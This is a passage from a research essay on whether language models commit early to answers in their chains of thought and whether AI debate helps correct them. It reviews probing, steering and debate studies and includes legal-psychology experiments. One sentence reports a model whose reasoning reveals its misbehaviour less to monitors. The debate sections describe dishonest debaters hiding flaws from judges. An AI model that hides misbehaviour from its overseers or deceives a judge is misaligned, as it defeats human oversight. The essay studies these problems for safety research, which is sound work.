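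It is less clear how many failures begin with an early error. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* classifies 89% of 484 wrong chains as trapped by an early error, with rates from 80% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. But this count leaves out chains that recovered from an early error and reached the right answer, so it doesn't measure how likely a model is to recover.

*The First Few Tokens Are All You Need* (2025) reports contrary evidence. The researchers took a right and a wrong chain for each question and sampled 32 continuations from each token. The two chains tended to begin alike, and their chances of success diverged mainly in the later steps, so many of the failed chains must have started soundly. The models tested, Qwen-Math-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were not trained to write long chains, which may explain some of the disagreement.

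### Finding the answer before the reasoning

A model may favour an answer before it writes any reasoning. Researchers look for this early answer in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes each token. They use a probe, a simple formula for predicting something from those numbers, in this case the final answer.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models that had no special training in long reasoning. The questions had two possible answers and covered anachronisms, logical deduction, socially acceptable behaviour and sport. Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning began. They averaged them over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

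w = μ_yes − μ_no

The result, w, is a direction in activation space. The probe scores a new question by how closely its activations point in that direction. Cox and colleagues report the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Probe score, range over five models |
| --- | --- |
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 |
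| Social behaviour | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Sport | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning generally helped most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, answered 65.4% of those questions correctly without reasoning and 89.6% with it. Its accuracy on anachronisms barely changed.

A high probe score shows that the final answer is predictable, but the model may not have chosen it yet. One question was whether a soldier at Iwo Jima could have spoken into an iPhone. If the activations already encode that the phone is anachronistic, a probe can predict the final answer even if the model reaches it only through later reasoning.

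To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues used steering, which here means adding a multiple of w to the activations at every token the model wrote. For comparison, they added a random direction of the same length at right angles to w. Large random changes flipped up to about half the answers, as guessing would on a question with two possible answers, but steering along w flipped more answers in all the models and tasks.

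Steering also changed the reasoning in some chains. One included the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer the steering favoured. In others, the reasoning stayed correct and only the conclusion changed. For example, one chain correctly identified limes as the cheapest fruit on a stall, but ended by labelling that statement implausible.

The Messi example closely resembles confirmation bias, because a leaning towards one answer changed the evidence the model presented. But the researchers imposed that leaning, and they kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so they may have pushed it directly towards "yes" or "no". That could explain the limes example even if the model hadn't chosen an answer in advance.

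Other tests by Cox and colleagues show that a model can still change an answer that was available before it reasoned. They took correct responses and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of answers changed. They then replaced the original reasoning with similar reasoning that implied the opposite, incorrect answer. On anachronisms, a task where the models hardly needed the reasoning, 52% to 78% of answers changed, depending on the model.

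The evidence is weaker for models trained to reason at length. For gpt-oss-20b, the probes did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering flipped barely more answers than random changes did. Cox and colleagues suggest that such a model's answer depends more on what it writes. Their steering method may also not suit the model.

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) studied a single question that a reasoning model nearly always got wrong. The question was whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. They have to drive, because the car must be there. In 210 runs, Qwen3-8B recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Extended reasoning hardly helped, although nine of the ten correct recommendations used it. One chain mentioned that the car might already be near the car wash, but didn't explain how it would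 get there.

Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before Qwen3-8B made its recommendation, the oracle's reading was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated prompts. The reading was also "walk" in five of the six runs that ended in "drive".

This is weak evidence that the model committed before reasoning, because the reading just before the recommendation can come after much of the reasoning. At the start of the response, the oracle's reading was "walk" in only 6 of the 16 runs that ended in "walk", and the later rise to 10 was not statistically significant. The oracle's readings also depended on how Jo worded the question. After the model had begun to state its recommendation, the oracle identified it in 11 of 16 runs when Jo asked it to choose between "walk" and "drive", but in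 only 2 of 16 when Jo asked an open question. The model may also have missed the need to bring the car, in which case it did not neglect contrary evidence that it had noticed.

### When the answer settles

An answer can also settle partway through the reasoning. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated at every point in a short response the probability that Qwen3-4B-Instruct would give each of two verdicts. They counted the preference as settled once the eventual verdict had at least 88% of the probability and stayed ahead from then on.

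When the model was asked whether the sum of four numbers was even, its preference settled about 17 tokens before the verdict, which appeared on average at token 43. When it was asked which of two sums was larger, its preference settled almost at the start, about 31 tokens before a verdict at token 37. The model was always right on the first question but only 84% of the time on the second. Its preference probably settled sooner on the second because the model could compare the sums with a rough guess, whereas whether a sum is even depends on every number in it. The preference had also settled before eight of the wrong verdicts, on average 19 tokens before the model wrote them. Changing the activations shifted the model's preference but did not reliably change its written verdict.

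Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the timing in much longer chains. They cut each chain after every sentence in turn, closed the reasoning there, and made the model answer at once. If pᵢ is the model's confidence after i sentences, the gain from sentence i is

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The commitment boundary is set at the sentence with the largest gain. The tests covered gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on two sets of maths problems, one of logic puzzles and one of graduate-level science questions.

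Confidence usually rose in one large step. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest gain in the median chain was 4.6 times the second largest. After a boundary in the chain, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its level without reasoning and its level after the full chain. This boundary often came after only 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma 4 26B, while in gpt-oss-20b it came after 43% to 68%. Sentences after the boundary opened with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often as sentences before it, so these words don't show that the model is still deciding.

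Scalena and colleagues then changed selected numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 problems, each by between 1 and 5. The table gives the share of final answers that stayed the same.

| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The answer clearly depended more on the text before the boundary, but the two tests were not equivalent. When the researchers altered numbers after the boundary, they left the earlier working in place. When they altered numbers before it, they removed everything that followed, so the model had no later checks to draw on. Altering half the later numbers still changed 28% of the answers, so Scalena and colleagues go too far in describing the text after the boundary as having little or no effect on the answer.

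Their data also count against the idea that a chain locks on to its first answer. They recorded every point at which the model was confident of an answer other than its final one. For gpt-oss-20b on Math500, 1,789 of 4,366 chains (41%) contained at least one such answer, which the model later dropped. These chains averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for the rest. Different chains for the same problem also tended to pass through the same intermediate answers, so separate attempts often shared mistakes.

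The choice of chains limits what the study can show about bias. Scalena and colleagues left out chains where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, the ones most likely to contain reasoning written to support an answer the model had already settled on. They also required the reasoning to raise the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, which should exclude most chains that ended wrong. Finally, they dropped chains in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one, because their measure could not distinguish the two answers. This removed about 9% of chains overall, but 57% of Gemma's on AIME 2025. The boundary they found is therefore mostly the point where a model settled on a correct answer.

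*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examines multiple-choice questions about images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong, scoring every option at the start of the chain, at each quarter and at the end. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option had the highest score by the halfway point and kept it. In the rest, the model settled on its wrong answer later, so early commitment can explain only a minority of this model's errors.

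Forcing a model to answer may also make it look more settled than it is, because it might have changed its answer if it had continued. In *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), researchers cut chains at each tenth of their length, sampled 16 continuations from each cut, and counted how many reached the original answer. For gpt-oss-20b, the median chain reached 90% agreement only after 80% of the reasoning. For OLMo and Qwen3-1.7B, it did so after 40% to 70%, depending on the problems.

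As a model reasons, it may even become less able to give an answer it could have given at the start. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), models working on arithmetic could often answer correctly from the prompt alone but did worse when stopped partway through their reasoning. Their answers became consistently right only near the end.

A model may also commit to an answer before its written reasoning shows it, as happened in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Chains of thought may be becoming less revealing in other ways too. According to OpenAI's system card for its Astra model, quoted in the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*, the model's chains of thought reveal less about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models, though this finding does not measure when a model settles on an answer.

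### Keeping an answer because it is probably right

A model that stops changing its answer halfway through may simply have solved the problem. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) describes this using π, the probability that the model's answer would be right if it had to answer now, and Φ, the probability that its final answer will be right if it continues. On average, further reasoning should help if Φ is higher than π and do harm if Φ is lower.

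Suppose one chain has π = Φ = 0.95 and another has π = Φ = 0.20. Further reasoning is not expected to help either chain, and each may keep its answer to the end. There is good reason to keep the answer only in the first chain, but a measure of answer stability would not distinguish the two.

Much late reasoning seems to be redundant. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found that five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their tokens after reaching their final answer. Their method stops a chain when its steps begin to repeat earlier ones and the model gives a stable answer with high confidence. It cut tokens by an average of 26.2% without lowering average accuracy.

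A simpler rule, which stops as soon as consecutive trial answers agree, did far worse, cutting the average accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 81.7% to 23.2%. When allowed to continue, the model must have replaced many wrong early answers with right ones. So an answer that stays the same for a few steps is often wrong and may still change.

Cox and colleagues argue that favouring an early answer can be efficient. A confident model gains little by working out the answer again, and if its reasoning contradicts a well-founded belief, the mistake may be in the reasoning. This is sensible only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. In Jo's car-wash test, 95% of the recommendations were wrong, even though the question contained everything the model needed. But Jo chose the question because another model had failed on it, so the test can't show how common such failures are.

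### Facts the model does not have

Zhao and colleagues found that longer reasoning did little for factual recall in most models. They also proved a limit on how much it could help with arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can infer from the question or from general patterns.

Let c be the question, A the correct answer, p̂ the trained model, T the full record of prompts and outputs, and R the final answer. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The theorem is

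I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

The final answer can't contain more information about the truth than the record, and the record can't contain more than the trained model. The proof goes through the record step by step. Each prompt depends only on the question and on earlier prompts and outputs, and each output comes from the same fixed model. The correct answer can therefore influence the record only through what the model learned in training.

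A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate. If there are m equally likely answers, then

P(R ≠ A | c) ≥ 1 − (I(A; p̂ | c) + log 2) / log m

For a birthday, m is 365. If the model learned nothing about the date, the inequality gives an error rate of at least 88%, however long the model reasons. A random guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time, so the inequality underestimates the error rate.

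Reasoning can still help despite this limit. The answer to a maths problem follows from the question, so a model may need only more computation. Many factual questions require a model to combine facts it has already learned. On FRAMES, a set of such questions, GPT-5 answered 14.6% correctly with almost no reasoning and 64.9% at low reasoning effort.

Zhao and colleagues also compared GPT-5-mini with and without a search tool on questions about obscure facts. With the tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged, and wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

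The theorem covers any procedure that repeatedly prompts one fixed model, even if the prompts include its earlier outputs. A debate between two copies of a model, with a third copy as judge, is one such procedure. If the model never learned when John Mylopoulos became an AAAI fellow, neither debater can supply the year. Any source that a debater cites from memory is no better grounded than the original guess.

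Debate could still bring out knowledge that a single chain failed to use. In the question about *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands*, gpt-oss-20b mentioned the right game but dismissed it. An opponent with the same knowledge could have argued for it.

Debate could also reduce wrong answers by leading the judge to answer "I don't know", as voting over several chains often did in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The theorem limits how many answers can be right, but not how many questions the model answers. If a model can get at most 20% of a set of questions right and answers 90% of them, at least 70% of the whole set will be wrong. If it answers only 30%, that minimum falls to 10%.

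To get more of these answers right, the debate needs information from outside the model. That information could come from a search tool, a debater trained on different data, or a judge who already knows something about the subject.

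## Why should an opponent help?

The argument that an opponent would help a model make better use of what it already knows has four premises:

1. An opponent looks for reasons that the first chain of thought left out.
2. The opponent can find those reasons, because it knows them or can work them out.
3. A false answer is harder to defend than a true one.
4. The judge can tell a good objection from a bad one.

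If these all hold, a judge who hears both sides should reject many of the wrong answers that a single chain would have kept, and few of the right ones. If any one fails, the argument fails too. For example, debate is little help if the opponent finds nothing to object to or the judge ignores a decisive objection.

### The 2018 debate proposal

Much of this argument comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In the paper's game, two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

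"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have ruled out Bali without knowing about the faster service. The debate can stay short because each debater picks the point that most weakens the other's case instead of listing everything relevant to the choice.

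The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle whether this is true in a particular setting, but they support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers below 100, when there are 25. She must say how many are below 50 and how many are above. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of her numbers is wrong, and Bob picks that half. She splits it again, and after about seven splits they disagree over a single number, which the judge can check without counting the primes.

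In general, let q be the question, x Alice's statement, y Bob's reply, and H the judge's check, which returns 1 if Alice is right. Alice can win a debate of two statements if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, some statement x survives every possible reply y. Longer debates add more alternating statements. Irving and colleagues show that perfect debaters could settle any problem in PSPACE this way, even though the judge does only quick checks. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half contains the lie.

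Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. They trained a judge, an image-recognition network, to identify a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels, three each. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though they counted an image as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4%.

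These rules favoured honesty because the liar could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport them. A debater that argues in words can make up evidence, as gpt-oss-20b did when it cited a CV it had no access to. The game's rules also kept some sound objections from the judge. Most successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9, and the honest player could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have had a line, because players could reveal only pixels with ink on them.

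In the 2018 proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. Opposing-side debate assigns the answers, which guarantees a disagreement even when both copies of a model would have made the same mistake. But whenever the first answer is right, the opponent has to try to make the judge doubt it.

### Producing arguments and evaluating them

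A theory from psychology also suggests that an opponent should help. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. On this theory, people produce one-sided arguments because reasons for the other side would not help them persuade anyone. They evaluate other people's arguments more critically, since a bad argument could mislead them. Someone who reasons alone mostly produces arguments and gets little of this scrutiny. When two people disagree, each argues one side and checks the other's arguments, so neither has to be impartial.

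Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues tested part of this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). People gave arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. More than half of those who did not notice rejected their own argument. They did so more often when it supported a wrong answer, so they were not rejecting everything.

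One criticism of the theory is that people who already hold a view also evaluate arguments in a biased way. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, and each group found the study that agreed with it more convincing. The division of work between arguer and listener therefore depends on listeners who are open to persuasion. Another criticism is that people also reason alone, to plan a journey or find out why a tool broke, and that success in argument today does not establish what reasoning evolved to do. The case for debate relies only on the difference between producing and evaluating arguments, not on the evolutionary claim.

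Language models have no such evolutionary history, so evidence for the difference has to come from the models themselves. The results from Kumaran and colleagues are mixed. Gemma 3 12B was more likely to change its answer when it could not see that answer, but it also gave too much weight to opposing advice, which suggests it may evaluate arguments poorly.

### Degeneration of thought

Liang, He and colleagues (2023) ran an early test with language models in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. They hoped to solve a problem they named "degeneration of thought", in which a model that is confident in an answer produces no new ideas when it reflects on it, even if the answer is wrong. This overlaps with confirmation bias, but it describes a failure to think of alternatives and doesn't address whether the model weighs evidence unfairly.

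Their procedure has an affirmative debater, a negative debater and a judge. The affirmative debater answers first. The negative debater is told that it disagrees and must give its reasons and its own answer. The debate stops when the judge decides, at the end of a round, that it has produced the right solution. If that hasn't happened after three rounds, the judge must extract an answer from the transcript. The debaters aren't assigned answers in advance and may concede points, so this is a looser form of opposing-side debate.

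One of their problems concerns two circles. Circle A has a third of the radius of circle B and rolls around the outside of B, without slipping, until it is back where it started. How many times does A turn? If A has radius r, its circumference is 2πr and B's is 6πr, which suggests

6πr / 2πr = 3

That would be right if A rolled along a straight track as long as B's circumference. But A's centre moves around a circle of radius 3r + r = 4r, so it travels 8πr. A circle that rolls without slipping makes one turn for every 2πr that its centre travels, so the number of turns is

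8πr / 2πr = 4

The extra turn comes from the trip around B. Even if A slid around B with the same point always touching it, A would turn once.

With an ordinary chain of thought, the model answered 3. In its reflection, it wrote that it had understood the problem, used the correct formula and calculated correctly, and it kept its answer. The arithmetic was correct, but the model never checked whether B's circumference was the right distance to use. In the debate, the negative debater counted three turns from the rolling and one from the trip around B, for a total of 4, which the judge accepted.

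Liang and colleagues tested the method on 200 counter-intuitive arithmetic problems of this kind, using GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken:

| Method | Accuracy | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo alone | 26.0% | 52 |
| With self-reflection | 27.5% | 55 |
| With chain of thought | 28.0% | 56 |
| With self-consistency | 29.5% | 59 |
| With debate | 37.0% | 74 |
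| GPT-4 alone | 51.0% | 102 |

With GPT-3.5-Turbo, debate solved 15 more problems than self-consistency, the next best method. It used 2.46 times as many tokens as a single chain of thought, so the extra computation may explain part of its advantage over that method. Switching to GPT-4 helped much more than adding an opponent.

The choice of problems also favoured debate, because Liang and colleagues picked questions with tempting wrong answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo got 74% of them wrong by itself, so an opponent told to disagree with its first answer was usually right to do so. If the model were right 90% of the time, the same opponent would challenge nine right answers for every wrong one. Debate still helped on more ordinary problems, though by less. Accuracy rose from 70.2% with a chain of thought to 73.8% with debate on the grade-school maths set GSM8K, and from 87.3% to 92.1% on AddSub, a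 set of addition and subtraction problems.

Liang and colleagues also varied how strongly the debaters opposed each other, this time on translations of ambiguous Chinese sentences. Moderate opposition worked best, with the debaters told that they need not fully agree because the aim was to find the correct answer. Translations were worse when the debaters had to agree on everything or disagree on every point. Liang and colleagues suggest that constant disagreement turns the debate into a contest. They did not repeat this test on the 200 arithmetic problems.

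Liang and colleagues present further translation results as evidence that debate reduces degeneration of thought. The two debaters' translations differed from each other much more than a reflecting model's first and revised translations did, which is unsurprising because one debater was told to disagree. The error rate is more informative. People judged that 29.0% of the translations violated common sense after self-reflection and 24.8% did after debate. Liang and colleagues call this a reduction in "bias", but the error rate measures mistakes in the final translation, not how the model weighed evidence.

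### Will the opponent find something new?

An opponent told to disagree will produce objections, but if it is a copy of the model it is arguing against, it may not consider anything new.

Some evidence suggests that arguing the other side changes what a model brings up. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded which side four models favoured on 145 moral and other contentious questions. The models then argued both for and against their own views. Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared the arguments without knowing which side the model that wrote them favoured. It rated the arguments against a model's own view as clearer and more relevant, and found that they tended to cite more evidence. Assigning a side can therefore draw out material that a model might not have offered for its own view. But the questions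 had no established right answers, so we can't tell from this result whether the extra material would correct a mistake.

Even a useful objection need not come from an opponent, since another independent chain might have found it too.

### Is a false answer harder to defend?

A lie has to fit everything else the judge can check. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog. The honest debater says that one spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar replies that it is a blade of grass. The honest debater then points out that grass would also leave green above or below the spot. Each reply like this forces the liar to invent another detail, until the two disagree about a single pixel, which the honest debater can reveal. They tried a similar game informally, with people as debaters, and found it extremely difficult to lie.

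The liar in that game knows the truth, whereas a model that has made a mistake may believe its wrong answer. In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, all four models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they already favoured. The researchers take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But it is a problem for correcting a mistaken chain of thought, because if two copies of a model both favour the same wrong answer, the copy that has to defend the right one is at a disadvantage from arguing against its own belief.

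Another possible explanation for their result is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared many of the debaters' opinions. The debaters would then have won more often on the side they favoured even if they argued no better for it. This would also explain why GPT-5-chat rated their arguments for the other side more highly. Either way, the right answer would be at a disadvantage in a debate where the debaters and the judge all favour the same wrong answer.

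### Can the judge tell a good objection from a bad one?

An assigned opponent objects to right answers as well as wrong ones, so the judge's errors can cancel out the benefit. Suppose a model first answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly. The opponent finds a sound objection to half of the 30 wrong answers, and the judge accepts 80% of these objections and switches to the right answer. That corrects 0.5 × 0.8 × 30 = 12 answers. If the judge also accepts 10% of the unsound objections to the 70 right answers, 7 become wrong and accuracy rises to 75%. At 20%, 14 become wrong and accuracy falls to 68%.

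Irving and colleagues raise the most serious objection to debate in their 2018 proposal, where they ask whether any argument could persuade a judge who already believes a false statement. People suffer from belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether they agree with its conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest possible remedies, such as a majority vote of several judges, better instructions, training, and leaving out questions that people judge badly. A vote may not help when the judges are all copies of the debating model.

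The judge used by Carro and colleagues seemed to rely on its own views. On average, it chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time when different models debated it. This is only suggestive, because on some moral questions one side is much easier to defend. The judge was also clearly biased towards the second speaker regardless of the arguments' merits, favouring it in five of the six pairings of models when the debaters spoke in turn. In an opposing-side debate where the opponent speaks last, a judge like this would tend to reject the first answer whether it was right or wrong.

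A judge can avoid some of these errors by checking an objection instead of trusting it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* identifies such checking as one of the conditions for debate to help on code and logic problems.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debaters who know that an argument is wrong may still be unable to say where the error is. Elizabeth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments, after seeing it in experiments with human debaters. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an example from cryptography.

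Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors with an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater divides the range of possible factors into intervals and says that each one contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but can't tell which. If it challenges an interval, the dishonest debater splits that interval into smaller ones, and the honest debater faces the same problem again.

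To the judge, a long argument with a hidden flaw looks much like a long honest one. If one of 100 steps is false and nobody knows which, a judge who checks ten will miss it 90% of the time. The PSPACE proof avoids this problem only because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then says whether his probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and picks one of the smaller claims to break down next. At the end, a person checks a claim simple enough to judge directly. If Alice identified the direction of Bob's error, she gains points in proportion to the size of the error. If she got the direction wrong, she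 loses points.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that his probability is too low, she gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her expected gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Bob has rejected Alice's overall argument without locating its flaw, and she can't profit from hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average over many questions, Bob can prevent a dishonest Alice from gaining almost anything this way, using only moderately more computation than she does. The computation he needs grows very quickly with the number of smaller claims per step, so that number has to stay small.

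In return, some honest arguments lose. Bob can also cast slight doubt on each step of a sound argument, and if the conclusion needs every step, these doubts together are enough to undermine it. Honest provers can be sure of winning only with stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. An argument with ten steps that must all be true has ρ = 10, because an error in any step overturns the conclusion and the ten probabilities can add up to 10ε. If a conclusion instead depends on what most studies found, and two thirds of them support it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and a revision in July 2026 corrected the main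 theorem.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, offer a simpler procedure for the same kind of problem. Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or he can challenge one of her smaller claims. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her, but fewer than half do. At least 17 of the 66 must then be false examples, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single false example could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore let him reject that argument as too sensitive.

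If the debate goes down d levels, Bob's chance of catching a lie in one attempt is at least 1 / ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this minimum is 1 in 64, so about 190 repeated debates would give him a 95% chance. Checking every claim in a tree with 99 branches at each level would take 99³, or nearly a million, checks. Li and colleagues also prove that no procedure can do substantially better if it can only ask for human judgements and has no information about how people reach them.

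So far, these guarantees are only mathematical. Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small models as the prover and the estimator in *When Debate Fails*, but performance did not clearly improve in either role. Their experiments did not test obfuscated arguments.

A worked solution to a maths problem is usually the sensitive kind of argument, because one wrong step can make the answer wrong. This isn't a problem for short solutions, since a judge can check every line. It becomes a problem when a solution is too long to check in full, which is also when an opponent would be most useful.

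## What happens when people are made to argue opposite sides?

Courts relied on debate between opposing sides long before AI researchers proposed it. In an adversary system like the American one, each side's lawyer presents a one-sided case, and a fairly passive judge or jury decides. In the inquisitorial systems of continental Europe, the judge does most of the questioning. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that a judge who leads the inquiry tends to make up their mind too soon.

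Freedman (1998), in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, quotes Fuller's argument that a judge needs a tentative theory of the case to tell which testimony is relevant. According to Fuller, once a familiar pattern seems to emerge, the judge labels the case and pays less attention to whatever doesn't fit. Fuller thought that this could happen even to a careful and patient judge, and that only opposed advocates could prevent it. A judge who labels a case too soon closely resembles a model that commits to an answer early in its chain of thought.

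### Testing Fuller's claim

In 1972, the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and their student Allan Lind tested the claim in "Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking". Damaska (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, describes the experiment in detail. College students acted as judges and had to decide whether a man who had used force against an attacker in a tavern brawl had acted in lawful self-defence. They heard 50 short statements of fact, half suggesting that he had and half that he hadn't.

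Before the trial, the researchers led half of the students to expect a guilty defendant by reading them a series of cases in which similar acts had mostly been unlawful, according to Diamond and Zeisel's (1977) *Book Review* of Thibaut and Walker's later book on the project. In the adversary version of the trial, one student read out the prosecution's 25 facts and another read out the defence's. In the other version, one person read out all 50, still sorted into two groups. Both versions contained the same information, so the experiment isolates the effect of having two presenters.

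Students with no prior expectation reached similar verdicts in both versions. Those who expected guilt convicted significantly more often when they heard everything from one person. The gap was widest partway through, when they had heard only the facts against the defendant.

Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners discount what an advocate tells them because they expect it to be one-sided, but trust a single presenter to be balanced. If so, a second presenter helps by making the first one's partisanship obvious, even if the second adds no new facts. The side that spoke last also had more influence.

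Damaska accepted these findings but denied that they showed which system is better at finding the truth. The case had no right answer, so the students who resisted their bias may have reached the wrong verdict. The students also took every statement as true, which made the exercise more like hearing closing speeches than weighing evidence. Both groups only listened, whereas the judge in a real inquisitorial trial questions the witnesses. Damaska added that the facts were perfectly balanced, which is unusual, and that the effect might disappear if judges had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt.

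He proposed a better test in which researchers would film a staged crime, list everything a viewer could observe, and have people who had watched the film testify at mock trials. Some judges would question these witnesses themselves, and others would listen to two lawyers question them. The researchers could then check each judge's findings against the film.

The 1972 study is still useful here, although Freedman, who defends the adversary system, thinks that criticisms like these destroy its usefulness. It found that adding a second presenter reduced the effect of a prior belief when the information stayed the same. The study did not measure accuracy, whereas most experiments with language models measure accuracy but not bias.

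Hearing two sides does not eliminate the bias. Newswise reported that Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo gave student mock jurors the opening arguments and witness statements from either a civil case (126 students) or a criminal one (122 students). All the students first watched an official video warning jurors against hasty conclusions. After each piece of evidence, they marked which party it favoured and which verdict they were leaning towards. They tended to read new evidence as favouring the side that was already ahead. The experiment had no version with a single presenter, so the bias could have been worse without the opposing arguments.

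### What advocates look for and what they pass on

An opponent can also change which facts reach the judge. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had 104 first-year law students investigate a similar case by buying facts, each costing more than the last. They told half the students to win for a client and half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also set the share of facts that favoured a student's side at 25%, 50% or 75%. The table gives the average number of facts students bought, combining those who faced a partisan opponent with those who faced a neutral one.

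| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Told to win for a client | Told to help the judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Only the difference in the top row is statistically significant. Partisans searched harder than neutral investigators when the facts were against them, and a debater who has to defend an unpopular answer is in the same position. Diamond and Zeisel doubt that real lawyers would behave this way, because a lawyer with many cases may work harder on the ones that look winnable.

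The partisans then passed on almost nothing that hurt their client. Lind and colleagues scored each presentation from 0 (the same mix of facts the student had found) to 1 (the most one-sided selection possible). Neutral students scored close to 0. Partisans averaged about 0.95 against a neutral opponent and 0.85 against another partisan. They may have scored lower against other partisans because they revealed some damaging facts before their opponent could, as Diamond and Zeisel say criminal defence lawyers often do with a client's record.

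Harder searching by the weaker side makes a lopsided case look closer than it is. When both students were partisans, the one with 25% of the facts in their favour bought 27.5 on average, and the one with 75% bought 17.0. If each passed on only the favourable ones, the judge would hear

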